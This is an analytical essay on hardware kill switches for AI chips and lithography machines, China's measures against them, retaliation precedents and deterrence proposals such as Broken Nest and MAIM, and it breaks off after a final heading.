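The United States would lose far more compute than China from a halt at TSMC. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China, as in Epoch AI's estimate of where AI compute has gone since 2022. If each country's stock grows 1.34-fold in the first year instead of 2.6-fold, the United States ends the year with 91 fewer units than it would have had, and China with 13 fewer. China's actual loss would be smaller, because its own fabs would keep producing.

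Domino Theory's *The feedback loop driving the Taiwan crisis* quotes Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang as saying, "No TSMC, no Nvidia." Google, Amazon and AMD depend on TSMC in the same way. If the shutoff were limited to Taiwan, TSMC's plants in Arizona could keep running, but their processors would still need packaging, and the plants could not make up for Taiwan's much larger output.

The losses would extend well beyond AI, since phones, personal computers and many other products use TSMC's chips. TSMC's suppliers would also suffer, including ASML and the memory makers whose chips are packaged with TSMC's processors. Companies that already owned many AI chips would fare better than those that rented them, because rental prices would almost certainly rise.

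The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expects a war to deprive everyone of Taiwanese production while disrupting Chinese chipmaking less. It argues that China would struggle to win the cooperation of TSMC's engineers even if it captured Taiwan, and that Chinese production would be hard for outsiders to stop without bombing the fabs. On that view, a halt in Taiwanese production would narrow the American lead in compute, slowly at first because Huawei produces so little. Stricter enforcement has the opposite effect in Rhodium Group's scenario.

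A US government that asked ASML to stop TSMC's machines would therefore give up most of a year's growth in American compute. That might make sense if China was about to take over the fabs and the United States expected to lose their output anyway. If the aim was only to slow Chinese AI development, closing the accounts Chinese developers use to rent compute and stopping chip smugglers would harm American companies much less.

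## How rivals reduce their exposure in advance

China began turning away from Nvidia's chips well before the American rules of November 2026, and one of its stated reasons was a shutdown function that nobody has shown to exist. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip. The US government had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

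In its notice, the CAC cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" was mature. It also cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking in exported chips, referring to the Chip Security Act. *"Sophisticated" backdoors* says that heise knew of no confirmation that such technology existed, and it questions which experts the regulator meant. The CAC was reasoning from what Nvidia could build and what Congress might require, and did not claim to have found a kill switch in an H20. Nvidia denied that there was one.

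### Two years of bans and exceptions

Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. The wording was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Many buyers cancelled their contracts (Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*). In November 2025 Beijing reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed.

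In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, about six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers for a 25% surcharge (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025)). The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy on 13 January 2026, and that same week Chinese customs officials told their agents not to let H200s in. One person briefed on the order called it "basically a ban for now" (Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia's H200 imports, sources say* (2026)).

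Beijing relaxed the ban in July, when the biggest AI companies were short of computing power. Companies had to state how many H200s they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials wanted them to train models on the H200s and run finished models on Chinese chips. The first deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each had US permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

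By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the latest quarter and planned no more shipments, but she gave no reason for stopping (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

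The figures of $2.4 billion and 600,000 chips are hard to reconcile. A server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan in mainland China in late 2025, or roughly $37,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 chips. Either Nvidia recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales in other quarters or to other buyers, or 600,000 is too high.

If it is right, Beijing was turning down a lot of computing power. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 600,000 H200s would add about a third to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are in China.

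### Fear of a switch, industrial policy or bargaining

Some of this policy is consistent with a real fear of remote shutdown. The guidance was strictest for government and security work, where a shutdown would do the most damage. The preference for Chinese chips in inference is also consistent with that fear, because losing the chips that run finished models would interrupt services immediately, while losing a training run would delay a future model.

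Other decisions are easier to explain by competition than by security. In spring 2026 Beijing blocked the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card. It also told its largest AI companies to stop buying certain Nvidia processors because Huawei's and Cambricon's now matched them, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*. The H200 comes from the same company as the H20 and depends on the same kind of signed firmware, yet Beijing partly let it in. The difference is that no Chinese chip can yet replace the H200 for training.

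AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes procurement records according to which a university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026. The records don't prove that regulators approved the purchase. But an institution would be unlikely to buy chips that it expected Washington to switch off.

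Beijing may at first have restricted Nvidia's chips partly as a bargaining tactic. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* reports that some experts saw Beijing's H20 ban as a way to obtain better chips. The H200 offer followed within months. HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* suggested the same motive for the customs order in January. But Beijing then kept out most of the chips it had supposedly been bargaining for. Bargaining therefore explains little of what it did later, unless it was holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

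Industrial policy is the main reason China limits imports of Nvidia chips. Chinese regulators considered letting companies import H200s only if they also invested in Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the July exception as a temporary remedy for a shortage of training capacity. Fear of a remote shutdown probably strengthened the case for a policy that Beijing already wanted. Whatever the motive, fewer of China's future chips will come from Nvidia.

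### Disconnecting machines and freezing their software

A rival can also protect equipment it already has. No single defence works against every kind of switch.

| Defence | Against remote shutoff | Against expiring permission | Against service withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting machines | Works if done before the command arrives | Does not help | Makes faults harder to diagnose |
| Freezing software versions | Blocks a shutoff that would arrive in an update | Helps only if the lock would arrive in an update | Does not help |
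| Stockpiling parts and chips | Parts help to repair damage | Chips without a lock keep running | Buys time |
| Training local service staff | Helps to restart machines | Helps only if the staff can break the lock | Works for some faults |
| Buying domestic chips and tools | Works | Works | Works, if the domestic maker has its own parts |

Disconnecting a machine is the cheapest and fastest of these measures. The owner of a data centre can block traffic to Nvidia's servers and still serve its own customers. A fab loses more, because specialists abroad can no longer examine a faulty lithography machine remotely and someone has to travel to it. It is not publicly known whether Chinese fabs have disconnected their DUV machines. A fab that still uses ASML's engineers would also have to check the laptops and software they bring.

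Ruter, which runs Oslo's public transport, has tested this defence more openly than any chipmaker. In 2025 it drove electric buses into a mine to isolate them from outside signals and examined their connections. It found that Yutong, the Chinese manufacturer of one bus, could reach the battery and power controls over a mobile network and in theory stop the bus. Removing the SIM card would break the connection. Ruter also planned to delay incoming signals so it could inspect updates before they reached the buses.

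An owner who delays or refuses updates loses more over time by missing improvements and compatibility with newer software. For fabs, the improvements matter enough that *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) urges the United States and its allies to restrict upgrades to China's older machines.

The software version an owner freezes may already contain a lock. In 2022, several Polish regional trains would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, examined the software and reported that it disabled trains that had stood in competitors' workshops. Newag, the manufacturer, denies putting in such a lock. The researchers got the trains running again, but only after the trains had failed and the operator had a reason to investigate. An owner that tests a new version on a few machines might miss a lock that activates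 only on a particular date or in a particular place.

### Stockpiling parts and chips

Spare parts keep much of their value in storage, as long as the machines that need them are still in use. China has bought many of them second-hand. Banks regularly auction old chipmaking equipment, and Chinese auctions offered older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Buyers sometimes use chains of intermediaries to hide where the parts are going.

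AI chips lose value much faster. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.6-fold a year, chips stored for a year end up with 38% of their original share of the total, so it makes more sense to install them immediately. The H200s in Hong Kong are therefore a poor reserve, even though they are close to the mainland. Hong Kong can't supply enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

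Chinese companies are still buying whatever they can get. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne's report on the Hong Kong chips. The shortage has driven up unofficial prices. An H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in the mainland by the end of October, three times as much as a year earlier.

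Such purchases make sense if buyers worry more about future locks than present ones. A card bought today needs no licence to run, and a later American law couldn't add a licence check to a card whose owner refuses new firmware.

### Training people to repair the machines

According to Reuters, a team of about 100 recent graduates in China takes apart EUV and DUV lithography machines to learn how to reproduce their components. A camera films each desk to record the work, and anyone who reassembles a component gets a bonus. People who can put a module back together are also useful for repairs.

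China has also hired people who already had the skills. Since 2019 it has offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, and subsidies for buying a home. Recently retired Chinese-born engineers from ASML were prime targets because they had sensitive knowledge and fewer professional ties to lose. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases.

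A rival can hire experienced people within months, but not enough for every fab. ASML's training takes a year and depends on working machines and experienced colleagues. A rival could train its DUV technicians on the hundreds of DUV machines it has, but as far as anyone has shown, it has no commercial EUV machine to practise on.

### Buying Chinese chips

The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to switch than the H20 summons had. Foreign data centres now need a US licence to rent a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected Chinese companies' compute to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million during 2027, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million (정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*). The rented share would have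 risen from 22% to 32%. Chinese companies were becoming more dependent on rented chips, which others could easily cut off, while Beijing tried to make them less dependent on Nvidia at home.

Chinese technology companies are now moving some of their Nvidia budgets to domestic chips. Tencent may shift up to half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion, on Nvidia chips. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance on its own designs. The Chinese government is also planning a $295 billion network of data centres that would run mostly on Chinese chips (Udinmwen, *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*, 2026).

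Chinese factories can't keep up with this demand. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Maybank analyst who says that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Some Chinese designs also depend on foreign factories. AsiaOne reports that TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are several generations old. A company that replaces an Nvidia chip with a Chinese one may therefore still rely on TSMC.

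This has already delayed Chinese developers. Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that losing foreign computing power could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. Alibaba may reduce its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the American rule "sets everyone back in China."

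Switching away from Nvidia's chips also means adapting programs written for its CUDA software to each new kind of chip. When the Chinese company SenseTime released its SenseNova Loop-9B model in November, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had it running on the same day (Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*). The name suggests a model with only 9 billion parameters, and running a model that small is much easier than training a large one across thousands of chips. The example therefore gives little indication of how soon Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's in training.

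### What China's DUV machines can make

China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. A die is the bare piece of silicon that Huawei packages with memory to make an AI chip. SMIC already uses the machines to make 7-nanometre chips and, according to The Economist, finer ones.

The estimate covers only dies, and Huawei's output depends more on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, so the estimate alone doesn't establish independence. Fedasiuk and Torres also argue for tighter controls on lithography, which gives them reason to emphasize what the machines can do. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output this year at less than 4% of Nvidia's, which is a better indication of its scale.

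The most capable of these DUV machines also come from ASML. Chinese lithography companies are well behind, and the largest, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, has mainly sold machines for 90-nanometre chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing a machine for 28-nanometre chips from a Shanghai start-up, Yuliangsheng, and that repeated printing might allow it to make 7-nanometre chips. A machine usually has to be adjusted for a long time before a fab can rely on it for mass production.

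### The EUV prototype

China's attempt to build its own EUV machine is the most ambitious of these defences. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Huawei coordinates the thousands of engineers involved across the country. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

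The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The team tried to match that size but failed, and made the prototype larger to get more power. Its main weakness is the optics, because researchers have struggled to obtain systems like those Zeiss makes for ASML. The team also used components from older ASML machines and export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, but a rival needs a steady supply of new parts to equip several fabs.

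The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, although people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. At the same pace, China would need until 2043. It should be faster, since it can study a working technology and hire people who helped develop it. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and only the timing was in question.

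Gilli and colleagues are more doubtful. They argued in July 2026 that an EUV machine, or parts of one, could help engineers copy components and understand some design choices, but would not teach them to make everything work together. ASML learned that through years of trial and error with its suppliers. On this view, even the recruits can help only with the parts they know.

Gilli and colleagues point out that the machine is also useless without materials made to match it. A few mostly Japanese companies supply the light-sensitive coating, and Tokyo Electron makes practically all the equipment that applies it for EUV. Two or three companies worldwide make the blank masks. Each material has to suit the machine's exact light and tolerances, so a country that copied the machine would then face much the same problem with its whole supply chain.

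This argument is convincing for commercial production, where a machine has to compete with ASML's on cost and reliability. A government that wanted chips for a few military or AI projects might accept a machine that was slow, wasteful and often broken. But the prototype offers no protection against a cut-off in the next two years, and probably won't before 2030. Gilli and colleagues think China's best chance may be to develop a different light source from ASML's, such as one based on a particle accelerator. None of these alternatives is close to replacing ASML's machines.

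### Why announcing a switch weakens it

A switch can deter a rival only if the rival believes it exists and would work. But a rival that believes this will also buy fewer of the chips or machines that contain it. Anyone who wants to keep the switch effective therefore has to hide it, and so can't use it as a threat.

A simple calculation shows how much a warning could matter. Suppose that from next year every Nvidia chip going to China contained a lock, and that China's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. Nvidia had 55% of the Chinese market in 2025, according to an analyst cited by Kok and colleagues. If it kept that share of new chips, the locked part of China's compute after a year would be

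*(0.55 × 1.6) ÷ 2.6 ≈ 34%*

Now suppose that Beijing learned of the lock and halved its purchases, and that Chinese factories could replace only half of the missing chips. The locked part would then be

*(0.275 × 1.6) ÷ 2.38 ≈ 18%*

The warning alone would slow China a little, leaving it with about 8% less compute even if no one used the switch. But a shutdown would then take away a much smaller share of China's compute, which would reduce the switch's effect by almost half.

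The United States faced this disadvantage with Nvidia's H20 even without a kill switch. Beijing cited American proposals and a supposedly mature technology, and its regulators began to discourage purchases within weeks. Even if industrial policy was their main reason, the proposals gave them a public argument that Nvidia has found hard to refute, because it can't easily prove that a complicated chip has no hidden functions.

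A secret switch would avoid the problem of rivals preparing in advance, but it could not deter anyone and would probably work only once, because customers everywhere would look for other suppliers after its first use. The licence designs of Petrie and others would also be hard to keep secret, since owners would notice that their chips needed regular permission to run.

Rivals face a similar problem in revealing their own progress. If China could show that it no longer needed ASML, a threat to withdraw service would lose its force. But a convincing demonstration would also encourage Washington to tighten the remaining controls before they became useless. This may be one reason for the secrecy around the Shenzhen laboratory. Public claims about Chinese lithography, however, may be exaggerated. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* raises the possibility of posturing and misperception. An American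 official who believed an exaggerated claim might use a switch early, while it still worked.

### American allies have the same worry

European governments also depend on equipment that an American supplier could stop supporting. In March 2025, several European politicians worried publicly that Washington could disable the F-35 fighter jets it sold to allies. The Pentagon office in charge of the aircraft said there was no kill switch. Defence analysts replied that the jets would not stay useful for long without American software updates and spare parts. Van der Putten made the same argument about ASML's machines.

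The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him, the Associated Press reported in May 2025. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Later that year, the court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

Replacing AI chips is much harder. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer, which opened in Germany in September 2025, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The European Union and its members are funding a €240 million project called DARE to design their own processors, but its first products will not match Nvidia's. European buyers can at least keep critical services on chips that need no licence. If the United States later wants them to accept chips that do need one, they could ask for their own signing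 key, so their data centres would keep running if the United States stopped renewing licences.

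## Retaliation, deterrence and escalation

Even a well-prepared rival would lose something if a vendor remotely shut down its equipment, and its government would probably retaliate. China has already retaliated against much milder measures, and in 2025 it did so within days.

### Rare earths and the Nexperia dispute

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into car motors, weapons and the motors that position wafers in lithography machines. In May its magnet exports were 74% lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets.

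The licences also gave China something to trade. That July, the United States lifted its restrictions on chip-design software under an agreement that included faster Chinese approvals. In October China announced much broader rules, including case-by-case reviews of rare earths used to make advanced chips. Within a month it agreed to suspend them for a year, and Washington suspended a new rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) treats the rare-earth controls as a sign that Beijing is more willing to escalate, but expects its economic leverage to weaken over time.

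The Nexperia dispute is a closer precedent because it involved the Dutch government, which would probably have a say in any shutoff by ASML. Four days after the economy minister intervened at Nexperia, China's commerce ministry blocked exports from the company's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of its chips. The chips are simple and often cost a few cents, but a car needs hundreds of them. Honda stopped production at a Mexican plant in late October and later estimated that the shortage would cut its operating profit for the year by about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion). China began exempting civilian orders in early November, and the minister suspended his order on November 19.

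In both cases, carmakers that had no part in the original dispute bore much of the cost. A government that ordered a shutdown would have to expect similar losses for uninvolved companies, and within weeks its own industries might be pressing it to back down.

### Pressure on companies, cyberattacks and war

China could also punish the vendor. In May 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, the American memory maker, a move widely seen as retaliation for US chip controls. Micron estimated that a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue was at risk. ASML has more to lose, since having to leave China could cost it up to $9 billion in sales. The threat of that loss would discourage ASML from cooperating with a shutdown, but once it had lost its Chinese business, it would have little reason to refuse.

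A cyberattack would be harder to contain. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had gained access to energy, water, transport and communications networks in the United States and had kept it in some cases for at least five years. They believed the group was preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis. The group is not known to have disrupted them, so its ability to cause lasting damage is uncertain.

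The best-known case of a supply cut-off followed by war is Japan in 1941. The United States froze Japanese assets in July and in effect stopped oil exports in August. Japan had bought about 80% of its oil from America and had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders reasoned that their position would only get worse as the reserves ran down, and they attacked in December. A country that lost its supply of AI chips would be in a similar position, because its existing chips would fall further behind its rivals' each month. The comparison is imperfect because chips, unlike oil, are not used up, so the country could keep running the ones it had.

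### The "Broken Nest" proposal

An invader might be less inclined to attack Taiwan if it expected to capture only factories that no longer worked. The best-known version of this argument is McKinney and Harris's *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole under a broken nest.

McKinney and Harris distinguish deterrence by denial, which means convincing an attacker that the attack would fail, from deterrence by punishment, which means convincing it that the punishment would outweigh the gains even if it succeeded. They argue that the United States can no longer rely on denial. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond.

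One proposal is for Taiwan to threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades. China also depended on those plants when this was proposed, so losing them would damage its economy in the middle of a war. To make the threat believable, Taiwan might build a mechanism that automatically destroys the plants once an invasion is confirmed, and the United States would plan to evacuate the engineers. The proposal cites Sweden as a precedent, which threatened during the Second World War to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded.

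McKinney and Harris write that neither this nor any other single punishment on their list would stop China, and they add sanctions, guerrilla resistance and the prospect of nuclear weapons in Japan or South Korea. They also want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not support Taiwanese independence, so that Beijing can leave the island alone without seeming to have lost it.

Taiwanese officials disliked the idea of destroying TSMC's plants. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told lawmakers that this was unnecessary because TSMC could not make advanced chips without foreign suppliers such as ASML. If China owned TSMC, he said, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg" (Taiwan News). Lawmakers had asked him about reported American contingency planning. According to Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war*, that planning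 included evacuating engineers, but there was no current plan to destroy the factories.

The argument resumed in May 2023 after the US congressman Seth Moulton mentioned blowing up TSMC as an idea that people were discussing. He raised it "not because that's necessarily the best strategy, but because it's an example", according to Liberty Times, which quoted him from the full video. Taiwan News reported that Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, immediately objected that it would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year.

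A remote shutoff seems to answer the main complaint, because it could leave the buildings intact. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) welcomed the reported ASML shutoff as a cleaner version of his own proposal, and thought involving a third party made the threat more believable. He also wrote that the Dutch government had practised using the switch, but Bloomberg's sources had described only simulations of an invasion.

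### Why an invader might come anyway

China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that Beijing would want it just as much if it were a poor farming society, and that an invader would already have accepted the economic costs. McKinney replies that these old motives don't explain why China has not yet invaded. He argues that it has held back because the costs outweighed the benefits, and that the prospect of capturing a working chip industry would add to the benefits. To show that some people in China think this way, he cites the economist Chen Wenling, who called in June 2022 for seizing TSMC. One economist's speech is weak evidence of what Xi Jinping would decide, but McKinney claims only that disabling the fabs would strengthen deterrence at the margin.

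McKinney is less convincing on how much the loss would hurt China. The argument in the 2021 article depended on China's need for Taiwanese chips, which export controls and Chinese substitutes have since reduced. McKinney himself points out that tighter US restrictions in peacetime leave China with less to lose in a war.

A more serious objection is that China might benefit if nobody had the fabs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to take an insurmountable lead in AI, they might attack Taiwan partly to cut off the American chip supply. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick consider politics the main motive and list good reasons for Xi to wait, including a weak economy and doubts about the army. But they also suggest that an attack would disrupt that supply less the longer he waits, because TSMC's plants in Arizona will gradually make the United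 States less dependent on the island, though probably not before 2030.

A shutoff would thwart an invader who wanted to run the fabs, but it would partly achieve the goal of one who only wanted to stop them. The United States would also lose far more compute than China if the fabs stopped.

The invader might also act before anyone could send the command. McKinney warns that China could first cut the 15 fibre-optic cables that connect Taiwan to the internet. He recommends satellite links through Starlink or Amazon's Kuiper rather than OneWeb, the service Taiwan was acquiring, because OneWeb is easier to jam and its satellites, unlike theirs, can't pass data to one another. If an invasion really took only 14 hours, the governments would need to decide in much less time.

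Chen and the Council on Foreign Relations would avoid this race by relying on the withdrawal of parts and engineers. McKinney replies that Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough solution, as they did with DUV machines. YMTC's survival supports his view if the engineers have years to work, but EUV machines are much harder to maintain, and an occupier might not be able to wait that long for chips.

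An invader might not treat damage from sabotage as permanent. Dutch and allied crews destroyed oil wells and refineries in the Dutch East Indies as Japanese forces arrived in early 1942. The prospect of sabotage had not deterred Japan, and by 1943 the region was producing about three quarters as much oil as in 1940. However, EUV machines are far harder to restore than oil wells.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

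In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply deterrence to AI. They expect states to fear any rival close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Other states would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and each side would hold back because it expected sabotage. The three authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

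Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM, though modelled on nuclear deterrence, depends on acting before a rival finishes its project rather than retaliating after an attack. The saboteur does not have to be identifiable, because the prospect of losing the project is enough to discourage the rival. The paper's example of activity that would justify sabotage is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human involvement. States would begin with mild measures and escalate if the rival continued.

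Hendrycks and Khoja write that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) ranks destroying chip supply chains among the most extreme forms of sabotage, well above cyberattacks on training runs. A software lock could have some of the same effect without destroying anything.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act, or that sabotage would achieve enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could miss a real breakthrough or attack over a false alarm. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that trying to pick the right moment would leave both sides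 on a hair trigger, and he expects AI to advance through many small steps, none of which would justify an attack.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. A state that believed world domination was at stake might carry on despite such a delay. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even then, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres and might choose safer methods.

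Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews the debate and estimates the odds. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at 70%. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together that makes

*0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%*

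These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a plausible argument can still have an unlikely conclusion when every step has to hold.

### Would a vendor's switch fit?

A vendor-held switch avoids some of these problems. If a rival's chips contained expiring licences, the authorizer could stop them at hundreds of sites without missile strikes or hacking, which weakens Mazarr's first objection. The switch also fits MIRI's suggestion to move the limit to an earlier stage that outsiders can monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres.

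| | Would the rival know who did it? | Who else would it hit? | Could the vendor reverse it? | Could the vendor repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software lock on TSMC's EUV machines | Yes, unless someone had stolen ASML's access | Everyone who buys advanced chips | Yes, if it could still reach the machines | Probably not, since owners would disconnect them |
| Refusing chip licences | Yes | Anyone who shares the locked chips | Yes | Yes, while the rival still used locked chips |
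| Withdrawing service from a fab | Yes | That fab's other customers | Yes | Yes, with less effect as the fab learned to cope |
| Closing rented accounts | Yes | Few, if the operator identified the right customers | Yes | Yes, until the customer moved elsewhere |

Reversing a shutdown would not undo the harm. If a lock interrupted a training run for a month, the developer could resume from its last saved copy but would still be a month behind. Even if the lock lasted only a day, the developer would know that the vendor could do it again and would start replacing the equipment.

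Remote shutdown fits poorly with mutual deterrence, mainly because one side controls almost all the switches. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a stable system of threats needs each state to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. The United States and its allies make the lithography machines and most of the chips, so China could not respond with a shutdown of its own. It would have to respond by restricting rare earth exports, launching a cyberattack or blockading Taiwan, each of which would widen the conflict. China might decide not to respond for that reason, but its opponents can't count on that.

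Deterrence also requires the rival to know about the threat beforehand, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that there is always somebody who hasn't been told. It predicts that any such deterrence regime will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms keep making advanced AI easier to build. If the threat is a vendor-held switch, a rival that is told about it will also buy less of the equipment.

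Some researchers prefer to remove the incentive to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to strike each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and protect its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry more resilient. A secret lock in exported chips would undermine a promise not to attack if anyone found it. If both sides wanted enforceable limits instead, they could share control of the licences so that neither could shut down the other's chips alone.

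### Use it now or hold it back

A government with a working switch has to decide whether to use it at once or save it for a crisis. Waiting preserves the threat and avoids immediate retaliation. But the rival keeps replacing equipment, so the switch reaches less of its compute each year.

A simple model can compare the two. Suppose that the share of the rival's compute within reach falls by a fraction *s* each year, and that each year there is a chance *q* of a crisis in which the government would use the switch. If using it now is worth 1, and stopping the same share of compute in a crisis is worth *k*, the expected value of waiting is

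*k × q(1 − s) ÷ [1 − (1 − q)(1 − s)]*

Waiting is better if this is more than 1. The table gives the value of *k* at which the two choices are equal.

| Yearly loss of reach | 10% yearly chance of a crisis | 30% yearly chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 11 | 4.3 |

If the switch loses 30% of its reach each year and a crisis has a 10% yearly chance, the government should wait only if a shutdown in a crisis would be worth more than 5.3 times as much as one today. That could easily be true, because slowing a rival by a few months may matter far more just before it completes a dangerous system than in an ordinary year. The model also leaves out retaliation, which would follow immediately if the government acted now but might never come if it waited. Both considerations favour waiting, unless the switch is losing its reach very fast.

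Chip licences would differ at first because their reach starts at zero and grows for as long as the rival buys locked chips. Using them early would therefore waste most of their potential. The best time to use them would be when the rival's purchases began to fall, and the rival would know this. A sudden drop in its orders might then look like preparation for a conflict and tempt the side controlling the licences to act while it still could.

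The options are more limited for EUV machines in Taiwan, because shutting them down remotely makes sense only when an invasion seems certain, and by then the connection may be gone.

### If someone else pulls the switch

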